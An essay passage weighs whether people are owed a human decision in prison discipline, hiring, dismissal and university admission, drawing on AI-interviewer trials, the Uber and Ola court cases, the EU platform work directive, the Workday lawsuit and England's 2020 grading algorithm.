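Prison discipline involves blame. If a hearing finds that a prisoner hid a phone, he might lose 60 days of credit for good behavior and so spend 60 more days in prison. In *Wolff v. McDonnell* (1974), the US Supreme Court required advance notice and written reasons for such decisions, but not a lawyer. The reasons for having a human judge impose a two-month sentence also apply here, because the prisoner loses the same amount of liberty.

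When a guard accuses a prisoner, the person who decides the case may work with that guard, and the prisoner might reasonably trust a program more. Another option is a human decision-maker who is independent of the prison. In England and Wales, an independent adjudicator, usually a judge, hears disciplinary cases that could add days to a prisoner's time in custody.

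## Hiring and firing

A court may not imprison anyone without a good reason, so a defendant starts with a strong claim against it. Job applicants start with much less. In many places an employer may turn down an applicant without giving any reason, provided the employer does not discriminate on forbidden grounds such as race or sex. A café owner who needs a waiter can hire the first person through the door and throw the other applications away unread. This is a problem for anyone who thinks the right to a human decision covers hiring:

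1. An employer may reject an applicant without considering her at all.
2. If so, the employer does not owe her consideration by a human.
3. An employer who lets a program reject her therefore denies her nothing that it owed her.

The first premise describes what the law allows, and an employer can obey the law and still treat people badly. It is also doubtful that the second premise follows from the first. A newspaper has no duty to run a short story competition, but if it does, entrants can complain when the judges read none of the entries. Similarly, the firm with 2,000 applications asked people to spend an evening on a covering letter, which gave them reason to expect that somebody would read it.

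This reply supports a claim to honesty more than a claim to a human decision. If the firm said in its advertisement that a program would score every application and that nobody would see those below 60, the woman with 59 points could not say the firm had misled her. Any complaint she still had would have to rest on the importance of work, the employer's power or the kind of judgment the program made.

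### What an employer might owe an applicant

Most adults depend on a job for their income, and many Americans also depend on one for health insurance. The philosophers Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argued in 2016 that, besides money, work offers excellence, social contribution, community and recognition. The importance of these goods shows how much people need some job, but it doesn't show that a particular employer must have a person consider them. People need food more than work, and a supermarket may still sell it through a machine. The importance of work is also a reason to want accurate hiring decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them.

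An argument from power fits employers better. In *Private Government* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson compares firms to governments, because managers give orders and punish people who disobey, often without having to answer to the people they manage. Anderson writes mainly about people who already work for a firm, but a warehouse that employs half the workers in a town also has a lot of power over applicants, while the café owner has hardly any.

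The program that gave the woman 59 points also made a personal judgment, because it estimated how good a worker she would be. Few people mind if a program rejects applicants without a license for a truck-driving job, because applying a fixed rule requires no such judgment. But if personal judgment alone were enough to justify a right to a human decision, that right would also cover hiring for a Saturday job in a shoe shop.

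It also requires more attention than human recruiters have usually given. In a small eye-tracking study in 2018, the job site Ladders found that recruiters spent an average of 7.4 seconds on their first look at a résumé, so an applicant who loses that look has not lost much. At that speed, one recruiter could get through 2,000 résumés in just over four hours.

The claim to a human decision is therefore strongest when an employer controls much of the work an applicant could do and judges her personally. That is hard to turn into a rule, because using the same program might wrong an applicant in a town with one large employer but not in a city with hundreds.

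### The first screen, the interview and the final choice

Hiring usually takes several steps. Suppose a firm's program rejects 1,800 of 2,000 applicants, and the firm interviews the other 200 by phone and hires one.

| Stage | What it settles | Rejections | Can the applicant speak for herself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First screen | Who gets an interview | 1,800 | Only in what she sent |
| Interview | What the recruiter learns about her | None | Yes |
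| Final choice | Who gets the job | 199 | Only if someone asks her more |

About 90% of the rejections happen at the first screen. A law that required a human to make only the final choice would not help those 1,800 people, even though no human has considered them. Yet a human decision takes the least work at the final choice and arguably matters most there. The manager who makes that choice may work with the new employee for years, and can explain the decision to the few people who came close.

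An interview produces much of the evidence for a hiring decision, though it is not itself a decision. If a program asks the questions and a recruiter listens to the answers, the recruiter can still weigh the case. If the program also scores the answers, the recruiter has less left to judge. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) describes such scoring as widespread.

### An AI that interviews but doesn't hire

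*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports the largest test of AI interviewers so far. The experiment took place at PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. Between March and June 2025, the firm received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an AI voice agent, a program that can hold a spoken conversation, and 13,557 to a human recruiter. For the other 13,396, the applicant could choose between the two.

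The AI followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and asked its own follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a human would decide whether to hire them. After the interview, applicants took a language and analytical test. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and test results and made the hiring decision, whether the AI or a recruiter had conducted the interview.

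| Out of every 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still had the job a month later | 46 | 54 |

The AI's interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five in the recruiters' interviews, although most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's to be worse. In a survey after the interviews, 3.3% of applicants who had spoken to the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of those who had spoken to a recruiter. But about 5% of the AI's interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% because the system failed. A revised version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) adds that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

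Of the applicants who made a choice, 78% chose the AI. Convenience was probably one reason, since the AI could interview them immediately. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* adds that applicants may have seen the AI as fairer and its interviews as more standardized. Among survey respondents who had a choice and thought AI would affect them badly at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer. The procedure may have slightly encouraged applicants to choose the AI, because the AI itself phoned people who had not replied, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted.

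These results are good evidence against a right to a human *interviewer* in jobs like these. Most applicants did not want a human interviewer, and those who spoke to the AI were more likely to get a job. The results are much weaker evidence about a right to a human decision, because every applicant still got one. People may be happy to answer a program's questions because they know a person will listen to the answers.

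The firm did use a machine decision at an earlier stage. It screened out online applicants whose "engagement score", based on how much detail they had given, fell below a threshold. The experiment included only people who had passed this stage, so it can't show how the others felt about being rejected by a program.

The setting also made it easy for the AI to benefit applicants. The firm had a steady supply of similar jobs and hired nearly anyone its recruiters thought good enough, so an extra offer did not have to take a job from someone else. If 200 people were competing for one job, better interviews might change who got it but could not increase the number of offers. Of the applicants who chose between the AI and a human, 22% still wanted a human. An opt-out would protect them without taking the AI away from anyone else.

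### What job seekers say they want

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would prefer to be judged by. The study randomly varied who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants the system wrongly rejected, and whether it offered safeguards such as an appeal. Each participant made eight choices.

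| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of choosing it, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with AI advice or after an AI screen | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can appeal to a human | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decisions | 12.8 |
| An independent body checks it for bias | 6.8 |

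Participants wanted a human to decide even when the error rate was the same. This counts against the view that people want a human only because they expect fewer mistakes. If people valued the appeal only as a way to correct mistakes, it should have mattered more to them when the system made more mistakes, but it did not. However, Wang and colleagues point out that participants may have doubted that an appeal would work well in a system that was so often wrong.

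Participants preferred a human who decides every case with AI advice over one who sees only the applicants a program has let through, but by just three percentage points. Under the second arrangement, applicants the program rejects get no human decision. The gap may have been small because participants imagined that they would get through.

The study shows that many job seekers would trade some accuracy for a human decision, although the choices were hypothetical and appeals in the experiment took no time or effort. Defenders of the better-decision argument therefore can't assume that applicants care only about accuracy. But applicants can want a human decision without being owed one.

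### When every employer uses the same system

One employer's mistake matters less if an applicant can go elsewhere. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same system in the same way, it rejects her either everywhere or nowhere, so the chance that all ten reject her is 30%.

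| How the ten employers decide | Chance that all ten reject her |
|---|---|
| Ten independent decisions | About 6 in a million |
| Five share a system, five decide independently | About 7 in 10,000 |
| Two systems, each shared by five employers | 9 in 100 |
| One shared system | 3 in 10 |

In every row, an average of three of the ten employers reject her, so each employer's error rate would look the same in an audit. But out of 1,000 good applicants, almost all would get at least one offer from ten independent employers, while 300 would get none if the employers shared one system, because every employer would reject the same people.

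The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman made a similar argument in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022). They do not think an arbitrary rejection by one employer necessarily wrongs anyone, which fits the café owner's freedom to hire whomever she likes. But they argue that it can become a serious wrong when other firms use the same program and the repeated rejections exclude the applicant from a large share of the available opportunities.

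Real employers fall between the extremes. Human recruiters share prejudices too, so if they all distrust gaps in a résumé, their decisions are not independent. Employers who buy the same software may set it up differently.

A shared system strengthens the arguments from importance and from power, because nobody can easily avoid it. But it is mainly a reason to want *independent* decisions. Ten different programs would help an applicant more than ten recruiters who all rejected her because of the same score. A human decision would help her only if the recruiters formed their own views. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness, so that a borderline applicant does not get the same answer everywhere.

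### What is different about firing

An employee who is dismissed loses a salary she already had and may have relied on when she signed a lease, moved her children to a new school or turned down other offers. A rejected applicant may need the money just as badly, but she has not made such decisions based on a salary from this employer.

Firing also ends a relationship in which each side had duties. The employee followed instructions and gave the firm her time, and the firm owed her wages, safe conditions and, in many countries, fair treatment when dismissing her. The International Labour Organization's 1982 convention on dismissal requires employers to have a valid reason. Before dismissing someone for poor conduct or performance, they must normally let her defend herself. The convention does not say that a person has to hear the defense, but its drafters almost certainly assumed one would.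 Fewer than 40 countries have ratified it, and the United States has not.

In every American state except Montana, an employer may generally fire someone without giving a reason, as long as the reason isn't an illegal one. Defenders of this rule point out that the employee may also quit without giving a reason. They might add that if she can resign by text message, the firm should be able to dismiss her the same way. The best answer is that the two sides seldom lose the same amount. A supermarket can replace a cashier within weeks, while the cashier may be unable to pay next month's rent. This answer is weaker for a star programmer at a firm with five employees, because the firm may struggle to replace her.

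Having people make firing decisions also takes less time overall than having them make hiring decisions. A firm with 500 employees might dismiss ten in a year. If a manager spent a full day on each case, that would take 80 hours, compared with 333 hours to read 2,000 job applications carefully. When the issue is one employee's conduct, keeping her also usually doesn't take a job from anyone else.

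Some dismissals don't require a human to weigh each person's case. When a whole factory closes, nobody judges the workers individually, so a program could send the notices. If a firm must lay off 50 of its 500 employees and does so by length of service, a program can apply that rule too. But if the program scores all employees on their predicted performance and the firm dismisses the lowest 50, the dismissals depend on an assessment of each person. Managers should then make the decisions, even though sparing one employee may mean dismissing another.

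The argument for a human decision is clearest in dismissals for misconduct, which resemble criminal cases. The employee may know things that are not in the firm's records, and she needs to tell them to someone who has the power to change the outcome.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Uber drivers have tested the right to a human decision in the Dutch courts. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the main judgment, Uber told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. The drivers could no longer work through the app and lost a lot of income. Nobody at the company had spoken to them or heard their side.

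The drivers suing Uber relied on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Uber replied that employees in Kraków had investigated each case after its software detected signs of fraud. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that people had been involved. In a parallel case against Ola, another taxi app, the same court found that some decisions about drivers had been fully automated. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) report that the Ola ruling made it the first Dutch court to recognize a right to an explanation of such a decision.

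The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a stricter view of Uber's procedure on April 4, 2023. It found that the company had not shown that the work in Kraków was much more than symbolic. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court also held that trade secrets did not justify withholding the information drivers needed to understand the decisions.

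The court expected Uber to prove that its employees had played a real part in the decisions. This makes Article 22 much more useful to the drivers, who could not have known what happened in an office in Poland. The same approach would also help the applicant with 59 points if courts applied it when an employer said a recruiter had approved her rejection.

The appeal rulings also covered decisions other than dismissals. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and estimating the probability of fraud among the processes that the court treated as automated decisions at Uber or Ola. Losing one ride matters little, but thousands of small decisions about rides can determine what a driver earns. Having a person assign every ride would be unworkable because passengers would have to wait too long. Explaining how the system distributes work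 and having a person investigate complaints would protect drivers better.

The drivers had asked for their data, so the appeal did not give them their jobs back. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber still had not properly explained its decisions to two of them. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union, says the court ordered the company to pay that amount, plus €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court thought a third driver had received enough of an explanation.

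Other drivers had won reinstatement in April 2021. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court treated their dismissals as automated decisions and ordered Uber to restore their accounts within a week. But the ruling is weak evidence of what Article 22 requires, because Uber did not appear in court to argue its side.

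### The EU's rule for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, addresses the drivers' problem. It covers people who find work through apps, whether employees or self-employed. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put their number at about 43 million. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that would harm the worker as much.

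This is a form of exclusion, since the worker does not have to ask for a human and the platform cannot rely on consent. For other important decisions, such as refusing to pay for a job, the directive allows automation but lets workers demand an explanation and a human review. The people who oversee a platform's systems must have the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. These rules address the problem of Uber's symbolic reviews better than Article 22 does. The directive does not require a human to decide who gets an account in the first place, so it gives workers more protection against losing work than against being refused it.

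The rule may be too strict for short suspensions. If three passengers report within ten minutes that a driver is drunk, the platform should stop sending him rides immediately. A person on call could make that decision within minutes, but a small platform may not have anyone working at 3 a.m. It would be reasonable to let a program suspend him for an hour while the platform finds someone to decide, though the directive makes no such exception.

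Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all the others missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia the day before. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists with those three. A directive generally binds governments but not private companies until national law applies it, so a courier in Paris or Berlin may have to rely on Article 22 for now.

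### The position in the United States

American federal law gives people no general right to have a human decide whether they are hired or fired. People who object to an automated rejection usually have to argue that it was discriminatory, as Derek Mobley did when he sued the software company Workday in 2023. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. According to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, he says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and was rejected every time. He also says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

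A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they seem, because if employers turn down 97 of every 100 applicants, about one person in 21 would get 100 rejections in a row by chance. But if the same tool influenced most of Mobley's rejections, he may be a real example of someone shut out by a shared system.

Workday is not the employer, so the court had to decide whether the applicant could sue it. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge did not consider Workday an employment agency, but accepted that it could be the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly handed over to it their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The ruling resembles the European one on SCHUFA's credit scores. It matters most when many employers share a system, because an applicant can challenge the tool itself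 instead of suing each employer separately.

In May 2025 the court let the age discrimination claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at this stage. Workday later argued, HR Dive reports, that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants sue over a tool's unintended effects. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin allowed claims under California law to proceed. According to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026), Workday had objected that the state's law did not cover people outside California who were applying for jobs outside the state.

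Mobley's claim depends on bias, so he could win without establishing any right to a human decision. Some state and local rules come closer to such a right. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias and to tell candidates how to request an alternative process. But as Wang and colleagues point out, employers don't have to provide one.

From January 2027, California's privacy regulations will generally require the businesses they cover to let people opt out when a program makes significant decisions about them, including hiring and firing, without real human involvement. A business can instead offer an appeal to a human. For hiring, it need not offer either if it uses the program only to assess whether people can do the job, and if the program works as intended and does not unlawfully discriminate. There is no similar exception for firing. California thus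 largely accepts the better-decision argument for job applicants but gives dismissed workers access to a human even if the program works well.

A California bill, the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone, but not to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI applied the same rules to hiring and firing. It entitled people to an explanation of an unfavorable decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one that keeps a version of human review and is due to take effect in January 2027.

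The proposed No Robot Bosses Act would bar employers from relying exclusively on automated systems in employment decisions, including hiring. US senators first introduced it in 2023, and it has not become law. The word "exclusively" has the same weakness as "solely" in Article 22, because a manager's signature might be enough to avoid the ban.

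## University admission

Universities have long rejected applicants without anyone considering their individual cases, and most people accept this. Admission is therefore a good test case for whether a decision wrongs someone simply because no human judged her.

### Four ways to fill a hundred places

Suppose a university has 1,000 applicants for 100 places on a course. It could admit the 100 with the highest exam marks, or hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. Its staff could read each applicant's whole file, including grades, a personal essay and teachers' letters, and choose whom to admit. Or a language model could do this.

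| Method | What it assesses | What applicants know in advance | How a rejected applicant could show a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam cutoff | Exam answers | The rule, if not the exact cutoff | Ask for a re-mark |
| Lottery | Only whether she meets the standard | The rule and roughly the odds | Show that someone rigged the draw |
| Human reading | Grades, experience and character | Broad criteria | Ask the reader for reasons |
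| Machine reading | Grades, experience and character | Broad criteria | Ask for reasons, which may not be the real ones |

Ireland fills most of its university places by exam cutoff. A central office converts school-leaving results into points and offers places to the applicants with the most, using random numbers to break ties. Examiners mark each applicant's answers, but nobody considers whether an applicant for engineering would make a good engineer. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% of the American colleges surveyed used a formula for at least some applicants, and 35% guaranteed places to some who met set criteria. Among highly selective colleges, the figures were 14% and 3%.

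Ireland rejects thousands of university applicants every year on their exam points, without a person judging each application. If universities owed everyone they reject a human judgment, this would wrong those applicants, but few people think it does. Some object that exams favor pupils from good schools, but a human examiner or admissions tutor could favor them too.

Lotteries are more controversial. From the 1970s until 2017, the Netherlands used one to allocate places in medicine, with better odds for applicants with better grades. In the 1990s Meike Vernooy, who had an average of 9.6 out of 10, kept losing the draw, which outraged many people. The government later guaranteed places to applicants with an average of at least 8. That rule involves no human judgment of the applicant either, which suggests people mainly objected to a system that ignored merit.

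So the absence of human judgment does not in itself wrong applicants. If machine reading wrongs them, it must be because of something that cutoffs and lotteries lack, most plausibly that it judges applicants as people. An applicant who loses a lottery learns nothing about herself. Suppose instead that an applicant writes about raising her brother after their mother's death, and a language model gives her 4 out of 10 for resilience. The university then rejects her because of an assessment of her character that nobody there has made or could defend to her.

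Some applicants might find a low score from a program less humiliating than one from a stranger, and a human reader may explain no more than a program does. Still, an applicant who wants a person to answer for the judgment has a reason to object to a program's score, and that reason does not apply to a candidate who falls just below an exam cutoff.

The objection to automated admission decisions depends on what the machine assesses. Scanners have marked multiple-choice tests for decades, and hardly anyone minds, because each question has a fixed answer. A university can also compare predicted first-year grades with actual ones, but it cannot check in the same way whether an applicant was resilient enough to deserve a place.

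### How England graded pupils without exams

English universities make most of their offers before applicants take their final school exams, called A levels, and many places depend on the results. In March 2020 the government canceled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report by England's exam regulator, sets out the method that replaced them:

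1. Teachers submitted the grade that each pupil would most likely have achieved, and ranked the pupils in each subject.
2. The exam boards calculated what share of the school's pupils had achieved each grade in that subject over the previous three years.
3. They adjusted those shares if this year's pupils had done better or worse than earlier ones in their GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16.
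4. They gave out the resulting grades in the teachers' rank order. If a school was due three A*s, the highest grade, its three top-ranked pupils got them.
5. They adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep overall results close to those of earlier years.

The adjustment in the third step used this formula:

P = c + r(q − p)

Here *P* is the predicted share of pupils at or above a grade, and *c* is the share who reached it in the past. *q* is the share predicted from GCSE results for this year's pupils, and *p* is the same prediction for earlier pupils. The exam boards could not find everyone's GCSE results, so *r* reduces the adjustment for those results when many are missing. In Ofqual's example, 6.7% of a school's past pupils had achieved an A*, and the current pupils' better GCSE results raised the prediction to 7.9%, which gave three A*s to a group of 35.

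The grades that teachers had suggested counted only in small groups. Pupils in groups of fewer than five got the teachers' grades, and those in groups of five to 15 got grades based partly on the teachers' grades and partly on the rankings. Ofqual said it relied on the rankings elsewhere mainly because teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades, and because some schools had been more optimistic than others. Using the teachers' grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year.

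### A strong pupil at a weak school

Leah is the best of 20 maths pupils at a school where nobody has achieved an A* in maths for three years. Her GCSE results put her in the top tenth of pupils nationally. In an illustrative table from Ofqual, 36.1% of such pupils achieved an A*. Her 19 classmates and all the school's earlier pupils had middling GCSE results, and only 0.5% of pupils like them achieved an A*.

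The past share, *c*, is therefore zero, and *p* is 0.5%. This year's expected share, *q*, is the average for the class:

q = (36.1% + 19 × 0.5%) / 20 ≈ 2.3%

If the exam boards have everyone's GCSE results, *r* is 1 and the predicted share is 0 + (2.3% − 0.5%), or 1.8%. In a class of 20, that is about a third of one pupil, which rounds down to none. Leah therefore gets an A at best, although her teachers ranked her first and expected an A*. Because she was so close to the boundary, the national adjustment might have raised her grade to an A*, but not because of anything she had done.

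At a school with similar pupils where 10% of past pupils got an A*, the prediction would be 11.8%, enough for two A*s. Leah, with the same GCSE results and the same ability in maths, would get one of them.

### Why Ofqual withdrew the grades

Pupils received their calculated grades on August 13, 2020. A later official study, *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), found that 59% of the grades matched the teachers' and 39% were lower, most of them by a single grade. But 10.3% of pupils lost a total of three or more grades across their subjects, and a pupil could lose a university place by dropping even one.

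On August 17 Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades because the public had no confidence in them. Each pupil instead received the higher of the calculated grade and the teachers' grade.

Protesters in London chanted against "the algorithm", as if the trouble was that a machine had decided the grades, but Ofqual denied that one had. Pannone Corporate's *A for algorithm or U for unfair?* quotes Ofqual's claim that the algorithm supported the "human intervention" of teachers, who had supplied the grades and rankings. A commentary from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, instead treated the grades as a computer's output, which would bring in Article 22 of the GDPR. No court settled the question. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old pupil, began a legal challenge partly on data protection grounds, but Ofqual changed course three days later, according to Monckton Chambers' *Challenge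 to Ofqual’s exam algorithm* (2020).

Ofqual's position is hard to accept. Leah's teachers knew her work but could not set her grade, and the exam boards that could set it never looked at her work. This was a machine decision because nobody with the authority to decide her grade had weighed her case.

An official applying Ofqual's formula by hand would have treated Leah just as unfairly, so we can't conclude that the machine wronged her. Her complaint is that other people's results kept her from the top grade and that she could have done nothing about it. She would have had much less to complain about if a program had marked a maths exam she had taken. An exam cutoff lets her earn a place, and a lottery at least gives equally qualified applicants the same chance, but Ofqual's model did neither.

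The public's reaction is weak evidence either way. Teachers' grades were more popular, but they were also usually higher, and the switch lowered no pupil's grade. The few pupils whose calculated grades were higher kept them, and there was no outcry that an algorithm had produced those grades.

Many critics also thought the model favored private schools. Pannone Corporate notes that many private schools had small groups of pupils, who kept their teachers' generous grades. After accounting for pupils' schools and subjects, Noden and colleagues found no evidence that poorer pupils were more likely to lose three or more grades. This comparison removes differences between schools, so it does not show whether some kinds of school did better than others. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) reports that reductions were similar across social groups overall, though at A and A* better-off pupils lost slightly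 more.

The model may have been more accurate on average than the teachers. When Ofqual tested it on 2019 results, excluding small groups, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result in 51 of 55 A level subjects. But the test assumed that schools would rank their pupils correctly, and a method can be accurate for most pupils while failing nearly everyone like Leah. Ofqual concluded in December 2020 that an appeal process had been essential so that someone could consider more evidence about unusual pupils, although the reversal came before anyone could use that process.

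### AI in American admissions offices

American universities have begun to use AI on the more personal parts of an application. Virginia Tech (2025) announced that one person and one language model would score each applicant's essays, instead of two people as before. If the scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. Staff make all the final decisions.

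*After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it* (Gecker, 2025) reports that the university expects to save at least 8,000 hours. The year before, it received 57,622 applications for 7,000 places, each with four short essays. At two minutes per essay, reading them all once takes about 7,700 hours, so the AI has replaced roughly half of the initial human scoring. Every essay still gets a human reader, but if that reader is tired and scores an essay three points too low, the applicant now depends on the AI to detect the error.

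The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) has used a program to score application essays since 2019. According to The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC confirms admissions essays are reviewed by Durham-based company's technology* (2025), the program predicts the score a person would give an essay by comparing its features with those of essays that people have already graded. The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025) reports that the program rates only the quality of the writing, from one to four, and that staff can override the rating. UNC says that its staff read every essay and that the score alone would not decide an application.

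At UNC, an applicant near the cutoff could have lost her place partly because of a computer's essay score, even though a person made the decision. The Daily Tar Heel's *UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how* (2025) describes staff presentations from January 2023, when the university had to move 700 North Carolina residents out of the group it planned to admit. In them, staff were told to pay attention to the essay scores, along with extracurricular activities and personal qualities, when reversing decisions.

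Gecker describes similar projects at three other universities, and ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges* describes one at North Carolina State University.

| University | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech | Interviews applicants on video about their research projects | Faculty review the interviews |
| Georgia Tech | Reads transfer students' transcripts | Staff no longer type in each course |
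| Stony Brook | Reviews transcripts; in tests, summarizes essays and letters | Admissions officers consider what it highlights |
| North Carolina State | Summarizes data from applications and transcripts | A reader goes through the essay and the whole application |

None of these universities says that it lets AI admit or reject anyone. Bloem and colleagues found that using AI to assess applications was still rare in the 2024–25 admissions cycle, when 1% of colleges used it to score written materials, 3% to analyze them and 5% to sort applications. Another 16% were considering automated scoring. Only 345 of about 2,800 institutions answered the survey. Virginia Tech had not yet started using its essay reader.

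### Where applicants are owed a reader

The right to a human decision should not cover university admission as a whole. If it did, Ireland would have to replace its points system with people reading each applicant's whole file, which takes longer, is harder to check and favours applicants who can afford consultants.

A narrower claim is more convincing. If a university asks applicants to write about their lives and chooses among them partly for their personal qualities, a person should make that judgment. The university can avoid this duty by using a cutoff or a lottery instead. Other duties also depend on an earlier choice. A country need not have juries, but if it gives a defendant one, the jurors have to listen to the evidence.

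For most applicants, the claim to a human decision is probably too weak to be a human right, because those rejected by one university can often study the same subject at another. The claim is stronger when a country has only one veterinary school, or when many universities use the same program to read essays. State universities may also owe their applicants more, since they arguably decide in the public's name.

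The duty would not be hard to meet. A program could read transcripts, provide a second score or point out something a reader had missed, as long as nobody was rejected for personal qualities before a person had read what they wrote. Virginia Tech's system appears to meet this condition. Universities should also tell applicants in advance that they use AI. One student admitted to UNC in 2025 learned about its scoring program only afterward and wished the university had been more open. Applicants, for their part, should write their own essays, and one who has a chatbot do it has a weak claim to a human reader.

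When admission depends on grades, cutoffs or formulas, clear rules and a chance to correct mistakes protect applicants better than a human decision would. Leah needed an exam or, failing that, an appeal to someone who could look at her work and change her grade. Under a right to a human decision, a person would have set her grade but could still have marked her down because of her school's record.
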